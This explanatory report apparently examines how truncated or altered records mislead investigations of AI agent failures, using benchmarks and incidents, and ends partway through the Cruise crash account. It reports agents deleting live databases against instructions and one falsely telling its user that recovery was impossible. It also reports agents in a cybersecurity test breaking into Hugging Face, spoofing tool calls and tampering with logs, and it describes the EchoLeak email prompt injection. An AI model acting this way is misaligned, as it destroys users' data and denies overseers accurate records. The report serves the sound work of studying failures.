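# How Degraded or Partial Records Distort Judgments About AI System Failures

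## What the record of an AI failure contains and what investigators infer from it

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a database, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and run computer systems, and some agents have done real damage. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists that case among 487 publicly disclosed events, some harmful and many only demonstrations of what could go wrong.

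Investigators rarely see an AI failure happen. They work from a record, which is whatever survives of the event, such as logs, transcripts, video, notes or a summary. A record may break off early, lack the instructions the agent received, or be altered before it reaches the investigator, and any of these defects can make a wrong explanation look like a good one. Research on this problem in AI is young and borrows from accident investigation, software debugging, forensic work on recordings and the psychology of hindsight.

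### One run in eight steps

In a hypothetical case, an online shop keeps its real orders in a production database and invented orders in a test database. An engineer asks an agent to empty the test database to make room for new sample data.

1. The agent receives its instructions: empty the orders table in the test database, and ask before changing anything in production.
2. It searches the project's files for the address of the test database and finds a configuration file.
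3. It opens the file. Next to the label "test" stands the address db-04. The entry is stale: three months earlier the shop moved its live orders to db-04, and nobody updated the file.
4. It connects to db-04 with a password from the same file, and the connection works.
5. It counts the orders and gets 48,210.
6. It asks the database for a trial run of the deletion. The reply includes a warning that the server has active replicas and that changes will spread to them. (Replicas are synchronized copies. Production servers usually have them, and so do some test servers.) The agent writes, in its reasoning, that replicas are normal on a shared test server.
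7. It deletes all 48,210 orders, and the database reports success.
8. It tells the engineer that the test database is empty and ready.

The shop has just lost its live orders.

A tool call is a request that the agent sends to outside software, like the search in step 2 or the deletion in step 7, and the tool result is whatever comes back. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, such as the remark about replicas here. The transcript is the ordered record of the instructions, the model's output, the tool calls and the tool results. The scaffold is ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools, assembles the model's input and carries out its requests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions can come from a mix of the task, the scaffold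 and the company that provides the model, so even reconstructing what the agent saw takes some work.

Telemetry, another kind of record, is structured data that software emits about its own operation, such as events, timings and error statuses. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common open standard for telemetry, advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and makes the arguments and results of tool calls optional. With those defaults, the shop's telemetry would list tool names and times but no errors, because every command did what it was supposed to do.

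A transcript also differs from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent whose transcript ends by announcing that the flight is booked, though the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Step 8 of the shop's run is a similar statement that sounds sincere but is false. According to Fortune (2025), the Replit agent also wrongly told its user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the deleted data would not work, and Lemkin then recovered the data by hand.

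### Five questions inside "what went wrong?"

The question of what went wrong includes several smaller questions, and a record can be enough to answer one but not the others. It is usually easy to tell whether anything failed at all. In the shop's case, the empty orders table shows the failure without a transcript.

Where the failure started is much harder to determine. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) treats detecting a failure, classifying it and locating its origin as separate tasks. In its test cases, which resemble the shop's run, a workflow picks up a reference that is valid in itself but wrong for the task. Later steps pass it on without any error, and the problem becomes visible only when a final check finds that the wrong record has changed. The paper distinguishes the origin of the fault from its activation (when something first uses the bad reference), the first visible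 deviation, the symptom and the final failure. In the shop's case, the bad address enters the run at step 3, is first used at step 4 and causes the damage at step 7. An investigator who works backwards from the damage meets these stages in reverse order and may well stop before reaching the origin.

There is more than one reasonable definition of where a failure starts, however. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, unless a later component had the explicit job of catching the mistake, in which case it is the step where that component missed it. Two careful people with the complete transcript could still disagree about whether an instruction to ask before changing production gives the agent the job of checking which server it is on. If it does, the decisive step is 6, where the agent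 had its last good reason to check. If it doesn't, the decisive step is arguably 3. When experts in the study independently labelled failed runs using full transcripts, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the component at fault, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The shop's trouble began before step 1, when somebody moved the live orders and left the file alone. Even a complete transcript of the agent's run would not contain that event. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) notes that an AI system can go wrong at many points in its life, including during data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident.

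The remark in step 6 is the most direct evidence of why the agent went ahead after the warning. Whether the agent could have recognized the mistake is a separate question that depends on the information it had at the time, not on what the investigator has learned since. A count of 48,210 orders may look suspicious for a test database partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning of it. To judge this fairly, an investigator needs the instructions, the file as it stood that day and the exact wording of the warning.

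Finally, responsibility depends on facts about people and duties that the agent's logs may not contain, such as who had to keep the file current and who gave a test password the right to delete live orders. It is also often unclear who acted. Kumar and colleagues record whether the agent acted, was the target of an exposure, or produced output that a person then acted on, and they mark the agent's role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

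### Three groups of causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) offer a scheme for explaining why an incident happened. They model it on the study of human error in fields such as aviation. They treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, sort the causes into three groups, and match each group to the records that can confirm it or rule it out.

| Causes | What the group covers | Candidates in the shop's run | Records that bear mainly on this group |
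|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the scaffold | A scaffold that lets a deletion through without human approval | Standing instructions, scaffold logs, system documentation and change logs |
| Context | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | The stale file, the powerful password, the vague warning | User instructions, outside content the agent read, tool permissions, tool state and tool errors |
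| Cognition | Observation, understanding, decision-making and carrying out an action | Treating the warning as routine; going ahead without asking | None of its own: chain of thought, responses, actions and timestamps, which bear on all three groups |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognition" as a label for visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming a human-like mind behind them. They also caution that a chain of thought is not always faithful to the process that produced the action, so the remark about replicas may be unreliable evidence of why the agent went ahead.

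In Ezell and colleagues' account, cognitive errors lie closest to the incident and arise from earlier system and contextual factors. A record that covers only the end of a run will therefore usually show the agent misjudging something, but not the file, permissions and design choices that led to the misjudgment. Those lie earlier, or in documents that were never part of the transcript.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could get the assistant to reveal private data. The public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A repair for one of these problems might not fix the other.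 They write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the outputs to determine which occurred.

### Where the information goes

Information about an AI failure can be lost when software captures it, while someone stores it, when its holder discloses it, or when an investigator reads it.

Capture is the first stage, and losses there are the hardest to repair, because neither a subpoena nor voluntary cooperation can produce a tool result that was never recorded. OpenTelemetry's defaults are cautious about recording prompts and outputs for sensible reasons. This content is bulky and often includes private information, and regulations may restrict who can keep it. The standard also allows software to shorten individual messages. These gaps become a problem only when something breaks.

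Developers may keep transcripts for only a limited time, if at all. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored by default. They propose that developers keep records longer when an incident needs further investigation. But if a customer takes six weeks to notice a failure, there may be no transcript left.

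A large investigation in 2026 illustrates the other two points. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI's offices from more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation that employs two of the three, notes that OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set in mid-August, after the investigators had pointed out limits to the completeness of what they had. Their readers are one step further away, because OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published account. (The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.)

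Even with unrestricted access, investigators cannot read everything. By Semafor's count, the three had six days on site and roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which is too much to read in full. Wijk and colleagues sorted the agents' messages with a classifier, which they say was especially unreliable at separating attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. A reader who relies on such a tool is almost as likely to miss a misclassified message as a deleted one.

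The problems described so far mostly make a record partial, meaning that something is missing. A record can also be degraded, meaning that its contents are altered or unclear. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident worked out how to "spoof" their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small in scale. Their timelines also rely on reconstructed timestamps that may be slightly off.

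An investigator can notice a gap and ask for what is missing, but a false entry looks like any other. Even a well-meant correction can create one. Suppose the shop's engineer corrects the configuration file an hour after the deletion, and the investigator opens it the next day. The file now lists the right address next to "test". Anyone who assumes the agent read this version will conclude that it looked up the correct server and then attacked a different one.

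### Three fragments of the same run

If the investigator of the shop's accident receives only steps 6, 7 and 8, they see a warning appear, the agent dismiss it, 48,210 orders disappear and the agent report success. The agent looks reckless, and the investigator would naturally blame its judgment. The three steps don't show that a file had labelled this server "test".

An investigator who has only the outputs, meaning the agent's messages and commands without its reasoning, instructions or tool results, cannot see the warning. The record shows only that the agent connected to db-04, deleted everything there and called it the test database. With no visible source for the address, the model appears to have made it up, and the investigator begins to suspect the model's developer of shipping an unreliable model. Chen and colleagues examined a published collection of 184 failures recorded in roughly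 this form, with outputs but no inputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of them. In their illustrative case, rerunning the original system to restore the inputs largely resolved the ambiguity.

A manager may get only a one-line summary, such as "AI agent with production access deletes live orders during routine maintenance." The summary is accurate, but "production access" stands out, so the manager blames whoever at the shop granted it. If the writer had chosen "after ignoring a warning" instead, the same manager would have blamed the agent.

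The shop is invented, so the example can show that people could misread the record in these ways, but not how often they do. A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at a real company, PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database at the hosting company Railway with a single command.

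OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a short AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. The founder, Jer Crane, saw "systemic failures", according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a news report that draws on Crane's post, faults the vendors Cursor, whose guardrails did not stop the command, and Railway, whose tokens carried blanket permissions. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that the agent reached an old interface that lacked the dashboard's 48-hour undo. The account also says that the agent's interpretation of its task drifted and that narrower tokens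 were available, though the token creation process did not make it obvious which one to pick.

These accounts differ in facts as well as emphasis. According to the news report, the deletion wiped the backups and PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab later wrote that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway had recovered all the data. The date of the deletion is also uncertain. The news report gives it as Friday, April 25, 2026, but April 25 was a Saturday, and a few paragraphs later the report places the deletion one day after an April 23 announcement, which would make it April 24.

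## When a record shows that something failed but not why

Investigators can agree that a database is gone and still disagree about the cause. Reading the record more closely often settles the disagreement, but it can't if the record fits several causes equally well. A cause is identifiable from a record if no other cause would have produced the same record.

Let *e* be the execution, meaning everything that happened in a run, and let *g* be the function that turns it into the record the investigator receives, *g(e)*. This function includes logging, deletion, redaction and anything else that affects what reaches the investigator. Let *c(e)* be the true answer to the investigator's question, such as where a wrong address came from. A record identifies the answer if *c* has the same value for every possible execution that would have produced that record. If two executions A and B have *g(A)*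 = *g(B)* but *c(A)* ≠ *c(B)*, a reader sees the same record in both cases, and any answer based on it will be wrong for at least one of them.

In execution A, the online shop's run, the configuration file wrongly lists db-04 next to "test", and the agent copies the address correctly. In execution B, the file correctly lists db-11 next to "test" and db-04 next to "production", but the agent copies the address from the "production" line. After that, the two runs are identical, including the agent's final message.

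An investigator who has only the shop's telemetry sees six successful tool calls in either case. The agent's commands and messages don't help, because in both runs the agent connects to db-04 and calls it the test database. The file's contents when the agent read it at step 3 distinguish the two runs. The difference matters for the repair, because correcting the file would prevent a repeat of A but not of B.

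If two executions leave identical records, later analysis of those records can't show how the executions differed, because the same analysis gives the same result for both. An investigator who blames the file without seeing it may be right by chance, but would have blamed it in execution B as well.

Nobody can list every possible execution of a real system, so a judgment about identifiability depends on assumptions about which executions to consider. Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, give a definition much like the one above and require investigators to state these assumptions and justify them independently of the conclusion. For example, an investigator who rules out execution B because "a model this good would not misread a short file" has assumed the conclusion.

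Liu and Chen examine a stock-picking system that they operate and that AI agents helped to build. In 2026 its account did badly and then rebounded strongly. The code and configuration changed during the episode, and the system had not stored which version produced each recommendation. The results might fit an account of one unchanged model that met a bad market and then recovered, but Liu and Chen conclude that their archive establishes neither a single unchanged model nor a unique cause. They had full access to the surviving records, so better cooperation would not have helped.

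### What even a complete record leaves open

Even a complete record of what happened may not show what would have happened under different conditions. The full transcript of the shop's run shows that a vague warning came before the deletion, but not whether a clearer warning would have stopped the agent.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. To test a suspected cause, they propose restoring the run to an earlier moment, changing only that cause, letting the same agent continue, and comparing the result with an unchanged continuation. For the shop, that would mean going back to step 6 and rewording the warning.

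A replay experiment starts from a saved state, which is itself a record and can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original. Agreement among several replays is therefore weak evidence that any of them matches the original run. The test involved no AI model, and the final outcome never changed, so it demonstrates a hazard of replay but doesn't measure how often replay misleads investigators.

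### Detection without localization

Zhu and Pu built their benchmark, TelemetrySuffBench, around pairs like A and B. Its runs come from small automated workflows with nine kinds of component, including planning, memory, retrieval and tool calls. Each workflow has to update a particular ticket, document or order. To create a fault, a program makes one component pass on a valid reference to the wrong record, and no error appears until the final check. Because the program planted each fault, the researchers know where it began.

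Of the 312 runs, 96 have no fault and 216 have one. The faulty runs form 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, workflow, symptom and ending, but the bad reference enters at a different component in each.

Every run appears in six views. The full view contains everything except the answer key. The metadata view keeps event types, statuses, tool names and arguments, and the links between events, but omits tool results and error text. The structural view keeps little more than types, statuses and links, and the redacted view replaces the content with a placeholder. The last two keep only fields that fit the general conventions of OpenTelemetry and of OpenInference, a related standard for AI applications.

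Five AI models served as diagnosticians. For each view, they had to decide whether a fault had occurred and, if so, pick the event that introduced it from a list. Zhu and Pu score detection with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, and recall is the share of failed runs that the model flagged. F1 reaches 100% only if the model flags every failed run and no others. Most runs in this collection failed, so a model that flagged all 312 without examining them would still score about 82%.

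| View | Detection F1, range over five models | Originating step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata, OpenTelemetry-compatible and OpenInference-compatible | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| Content-redacted | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |

With the full view, the choice of reader mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the origin in 97.2% of faulty runs, and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%. With metadata alone, the strong models did no better than the weak one, although all five still detected nearly every failure. (On the structural and redacted views, the weakest detection scores were about what blind flagging would earn.)

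The wrong answers also tended to name the same step. With the metadata view, 97.9% of all answers named the visible symptom, the update of the wrong record. In the shop's run, that would be the deletion at step 7. An investigator who got the same answer from five models might take this as confirmation, though the models would agree only because the symptom was the most conspicuous thing left in the record. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) describes a similar error in the diagnosis of cloud computing faults. It uses the term "confused provenance" for blaming the component that logged a symptom instead of tracing the symptom's source.

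### Which missing fields do the damage

In a second experiment, Zhu and Pu hid one group of fields at a time in 216 of the runs, 144 of them faulty. Hiding decision content, meaning which reference a component selected and what kind it was, did the most damage. The share of origins found fell from between 40.3% and 100%, depending on the model, to 0% for all five models.

Some of that drop was unavoidable, because without decision content the two runs in each pair become identical, and a reader who gives one answer per record can be right about at most half of the runs. That limit alone does not explain a score of zero. Here 98.1% of the answers named the event where the workflow first used the bad reference, which was never where the reference came from. The missing content led the models to a particular wrong event, rather than only leaving them uncertain.

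Hiding the registry that links references to actual records lowered accuracy by 19.4 to 79.9 percentage points, depending on the model. A reduced record with component identities, decisions, the registry and the final check's evidence supported 86.1–100% accuracy. Removing the identities as well lowered accuracy to 5.6–61.8%.

By contrast, the models had little need for tool inputs and state changes, and four of the five did at least as well without them. Qwen 3.7 Max found 40.3% of origins with everything visible and at least 81.2% without them. More detail about the later part of a run can apparently distract a reader from its beginning. In the shop's case, the valuable fields would be the entry the agent chose, the file it came from and the component that chose it, rather than the row count and success message, which describe the consequences.

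Zhu and Pu's results on identity have a parallel in runs that failed without a planted fault. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the agents' names from transcripts in Who&When, an older collection of failures in multi-agent systems. Accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell from 54.3% to 4.2% with one way of presenting the transcript, and to 0% with two others. Part of this drop is expected, because a reader can hardly give a name that the transcript no longer contains. Accuracy at identifying the responsible step is more informative, and it also fell, in the worst case from 24.0% to 3.2%.

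The central result about decision content held in two further checks, though both stay close to the original design. On new runs from the same generator, the models again found no origins without decision content. Zhu and Pu also planted a different fault, in which one component accepts evidence without reconciling it. GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of the 25 origins in the full records and none without decision content, while its detection accuracy stayed at 96.7%.

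### Answers to unanswerable records

A reader who cannot tell two causes apart can still decline to name one. To test whether models do this, Zhu and Pu took 72 pairs of records and hid fields until the two records in each pair were byte-for-byte identical. They instructed the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient if it did not support a single origin. They counted naming a cause as an error, even if the guess was right.

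The researchers made two versions of these unanswerable records. The sparse version kept as few fields as possible, and no model ever named a cause from it. The rich version kept as many fields as it could while the two records in a pair stayed identical. Here the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Named a cause from a rich unanswerable record | Same, when told to eliminate rival causes first | Declined to answer an answerable record: original rule → elimination rule |
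|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

Neither the rich nor the sparse records contained enough information to support an answer. Models seem to become cautious when a gap is obvious, but not when a record is full of names, links and statuses and still lacks the one field that matters.

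Telling a model to eliminate rival causes helped three of the five models, but GPT-5.6 Sol then declined a third of the records that did contain the answer. On new runs, the instruction also helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but still not Qwen 3.7 Max. Zhu and Pu caution that their rich answerable and rich unanswerable records differ in some superficial ways, so a model might partly be reacting to those differences. Even so, three of the five models named a cause from most of the rich unanswerable records despite a rule against doing so, so a confident answer from a model is poor evidence that the record supports one.

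### Failures that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues studied failures that arose on their own. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three existing agent systems. Two of the systems coordinate several components to answer research questions, and the third repairs software. The full record of each run consists of what every component produced, the inputs it received at each step, and metadata such as the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

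The main diagnostician was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, working as an agent that could look up individual steps. Removing parts of the record gave these results:

| Record available | Responsible component found | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without metadata and inputs | 54% | 17% |

The paper's summary says that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". That is a relative gain, from about 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. GPT-4o found the decisive step in only about 67 of the 220 runs with the full record and about 37 with outputs alone. It also had the correct solution to the task or the pass/fail result of the software tests, which investigators may lack. Without that information, its accuracy on full records was 26.1%.

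Losing the inputs made the faulty step harder to find but had much less effect on finding the faulty component. Someone who only needs to know which part of a system to inspect can manage with a poorer record than someone who needs to know exactly when it went wrong.

Accuracy fell here but didn't collapse as it did in TelemetrySuffBench. This is probably because an agent's output often repeats part of what it has just read, so removing the inputs leaves some clues. When GPT-4o misses a step in a partial record, the table doesn't show whether the evidence was gone or GPT-4o overlooked it.

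Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of failures in Who&When, the output-only collection discussed earlier, could not be attributed reliably. That estimate bears more directly on whether the cause of a failure can be identified from its record, but it rests on the researchers' judgement because, unlike Zhu and Pu, they did not construct different executions with identical records.

The problem persists with newer models. Zhu and Pu gave 218 of the TraceElephant runs to their five diagnosticians, which found between 9.6% and 24.3% of the decisive steps when the content was visible and none when it was redacted. The scores for visible content aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's, because Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of any request longer than 3,000 characters. The drop to zero is more useful because it occurred in all three systems and for every model.

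Replay, the remedy that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, has helped only a little so far. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4o rerun a system from a suspected step with a corrected input and watch the next three steps, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### From test runs to real investigations

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested diagnostic methods on several collections, including Who&When Pro, which consists of planted errors, and two parts of TraceElephant, which contain natural ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time without special training, found the origin of the failure in 63.6% of cases in Who&When Pro, but in only 29.4% and 15.9% of cases in the two parts of TraceElephant. The method Jin and colleagues developed reached 91.4% on the planted errors and 35.7% and 27.0% on the natural ones, but it had been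 trained on examples from Who&When Pro and not on any from TraceElephant.

These collections differ in run length as well as in whether their faults were planted. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, and a short run offers fewer wrong steps to choose from. Still, the best models' 97.2% with full telemetry is probably too optimistic for real incidents. The near-zero scores may be too pessimistic, because Zhu and Pu designed faults whose origin appears in very few fields, and a natural failure may leave other clues.

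Accuracy on natural failures remains low even when the whole record is available. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 natural failures with complete transcripts averaging 156 steps. The best of six methods found the exact step where the failure originated in 24.1% of them. When two people annotated the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time.

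Some of this disagreement doesn't come from missing evidence. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in complete transcripts, and their views differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the system to search the web first faults a different step from an analyst who accepts starting with code. The paper argues that many failures have several reasonable origins, and that tests with a single correct answer make models look worse than they are. In the notation used earlier, *c(e)* has no definite value, even with better logging, until someone decides what counts as the cause.

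A failed run may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and looked for an action after which success was impossible. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. In the rest, the agent stopped with the task unfinished, and the benchmark by convention marks the stopping point as the decisive step. On three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. A high score for finding the decisive step may therefore be weak evidence of diagnostic skill. TelemetrySuffBench avoids this problem, since always naming the final event scores 0% there.

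The diagnosticians in all these accuracy tests were models. When two failures leave identical records, no reader, however expert, can tell them apart from the records alone. But the habits of naming the symptom and answering without support were observed in five models that chose from a fixed list and could not ask for more evidence. A human investigator can call the engineer and ask for the configuration file. People may also jump to conclusions, but none of these experiments measured how often they name a wrong cause from a partial record. The findings apply most directly to investigations in which a model reads the record and proposes the cause.

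Detection may also be harder in practice than in TelemetrySuffBench, where every faulty run ended in a failed check. The shop had no such check, and its telemetry shows only successes. In a study of services written by AI coding agents, *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026), the logs exposed at most 13.99% of injected faults, mainly those that produce explicit errors, such as crashes. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a model to judge whether customer-service runs had succeeded, it called 99% of them failures, and its confidence distinguished actual failures from successes no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and successful and failed conversations could end with the same polite handover to a human.

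## How the start and end of a record change who is blamed

Zhu and Pu hid chosen fields from records that still ran from start to finish. Real records often lose whole stretches of time as well. Truncation is the loss of the beginning, the end or a stretch of a record, or of the tail of a long entry. Each kind of loss suggests a different culprit in the online shop's accident:

| Part lost | What the investigator still has | Explanation it invites |
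|---|---|---|
| Beginning (a late start) | Steps 6 to 8 | The agent recklessly dismissed a warning |
| End (an early end) | Steps 1 to 6, finishing with a harmless trial run | Someone else deleted the orders |
| Middle (a gap) | Everything except steps 2 and 3 | The agent made up the address |
| Tail of a long entry | Every step, but the database's reply in step 6 breaks off before the warning | The database gave no warning |

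When a log entry has been cut short, blame also depends on when the cut happened. If the logging software shortened the database's reply after the agent had read it, the agent saw the warning and went ahead. If the scaffold shortened the reply before passing it on, the agent never saw the warning, and the scaffold's design is at fault. The log contains the same shortened reply in both cases. A reader could tell that the agent had read the rest only from its remark about replicas.

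### How software loses part of a record

Tracing software divides a run into timed operations and attaches values to each one, such as a prompt or a tool result. Operators can set a maximum length for these values to save storage. When a value is too long, the software keeps the beginning and discards the rest, so the record of a long reply keeps the routine text at the top but loses a warning at the bottom.

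Records often end early because of a crash or reset. Many programs hold their latest entries in memory and write them out in batches, so a crash between batches loses the entries closest to the failure. Some transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation also ended early. Retention limits usually remove the start of a record instead, because automatic cleanup erases the oldest entries first. If the shop keeps its logs for 30 days, it will have a record of the deletion but not of the live orders being moved to db-04 three months earlier.

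The record of a long agent run can also lose its beginning through compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. As a run approaches that limit, many scaffolds replace the older messages with a short summary. If the scaffold then saves only the current context, the record starts with the summary instead of the original instructions.

Saving everything creates a different risk, that a reader may blame the agent for ignoring an instruction it could no longer see. For example, the summary may have left out the instruction to ask before changing production, while the full log still contains it. An investigator therefore needs both the original messages and the context as it stood at each step.

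Sometimes entries are missing because they never reached the log. OpenAI (2026) described such a gap in its audit logs, which list administrative changes to a customer's account, such as the creation of an access key. In November 2025 the company split one large service into several smaller ones, and one of these lacked a setting it needed to publish audit events, so those events were lost. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alarm for a drop in the number of events. OpenAI learned of the problem from customers in February 2026 and fixed it within about two and a half hours of opening an incident.

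OpenAI then tried to rebuild the missing entries from other data. It could not restore the field that identified who had made each change, and for several kinds of update it could recover only the latest change to each item. Suppose one employee raised a usage limit in December and another then raised it again. The rebuilt log would show only the second increase, without a name, so an investigator could not tell who had made it or that there had been an earlier one. OpenAI advised affected customers to consider using their own identity and change-management logs for the period. Its report doesn't mention anyone drawing a wrong conclusion from the gap.

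An entry can also be stored whole but reach the reader with its end cut off. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven AI models 100 software failures to diagnose and repair using logs, developers' discussions and the code. In one task, DeepSeek V3.2 requested the logs without a filter and got 16,515 characters, with a warning that the output was truncated. It ignored the warning and changed the code based on incomplete data. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed its search from 15,729 characters to 264, which isolated the relevant error, and it succeeded.

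Ignored truncation warnings made up 15% of the failure signals that Kottamasu and colleagues identified in these tasks. An AI reader can therefore fail to account for a cut even when it is marked, though the missing lines might not have saved the attempts.

### Why a late start favours blaming the last actor

Most serious failures have several contributors, and some of them act long before any damage occurs. A record that starts late includes whoever acted last but leaves out the early contributors. Readers tend to look for a cause among the people and systems they can see. If all of this is true, readers of a record that starts late will blame the last actor more often than readers of the complete record would.

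Ezell and colleagues' ordering of causes supports the point about timing, but the evidence for the point about readers is weaker. Zhu and Pu's models attributed failures to later steps when evidence of the origin was missing, but those records lacked certain fields rather than a stretch of time, and the study had no human readers. A direct test would show people records of the same failure that start at different points and compare whom they blamed.

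The last actor is sometimes at fault, and then a record that starts late may still lead to the right answer. A late start can also protect the last actor by leaving out evidence. A record of the shop's run that begins at step 6 omits the instruction to ask before changing anything in production, which is some of the best evidence against the agent. A late start is a reason to look for earlier contributors, but not to excuse the last one.

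A record that ends early omits whatever happened after the cut, which protects whoever was responsible for it from blame. Both kinds of truncation occurred after one well-documented crash.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. The Nissan driver had fled.

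Cruise (2024) released the most detailed account of what people saw afterwards, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors. The report draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors, but the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) adds that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not describe General Motors' own.

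A fire department statement described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle but did not mention the Nissan. The first news stories also left out the Nissan, effectively starting their account late, and blamed the robotaxi for the collision.

Cruise knew this was wrong, because within minutes the car had transmitted a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman. The company made a slowed-down, 21-second version for journalists. It corrected the late start but ended too early, at about the moment the robotaxi reached her. A viewer would blame the Nissan's driver and see nothing wrong with the robotaxi's behaviour.

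At first Cruise had only a short video to show. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, became available at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. One of the nine views showed the dragging. By about 7 a.m. senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to give journalists the full video. Staff kept showing the short version and telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

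Government officials saw different amounts:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, watched over a poor internet connection. According to at least two participants, the presenter once paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA received the complete file less than three hours later.
- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, maintains that its footage ended when the robotaxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting said that they had shown the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video and that connection problems might well have hidden the dragging.
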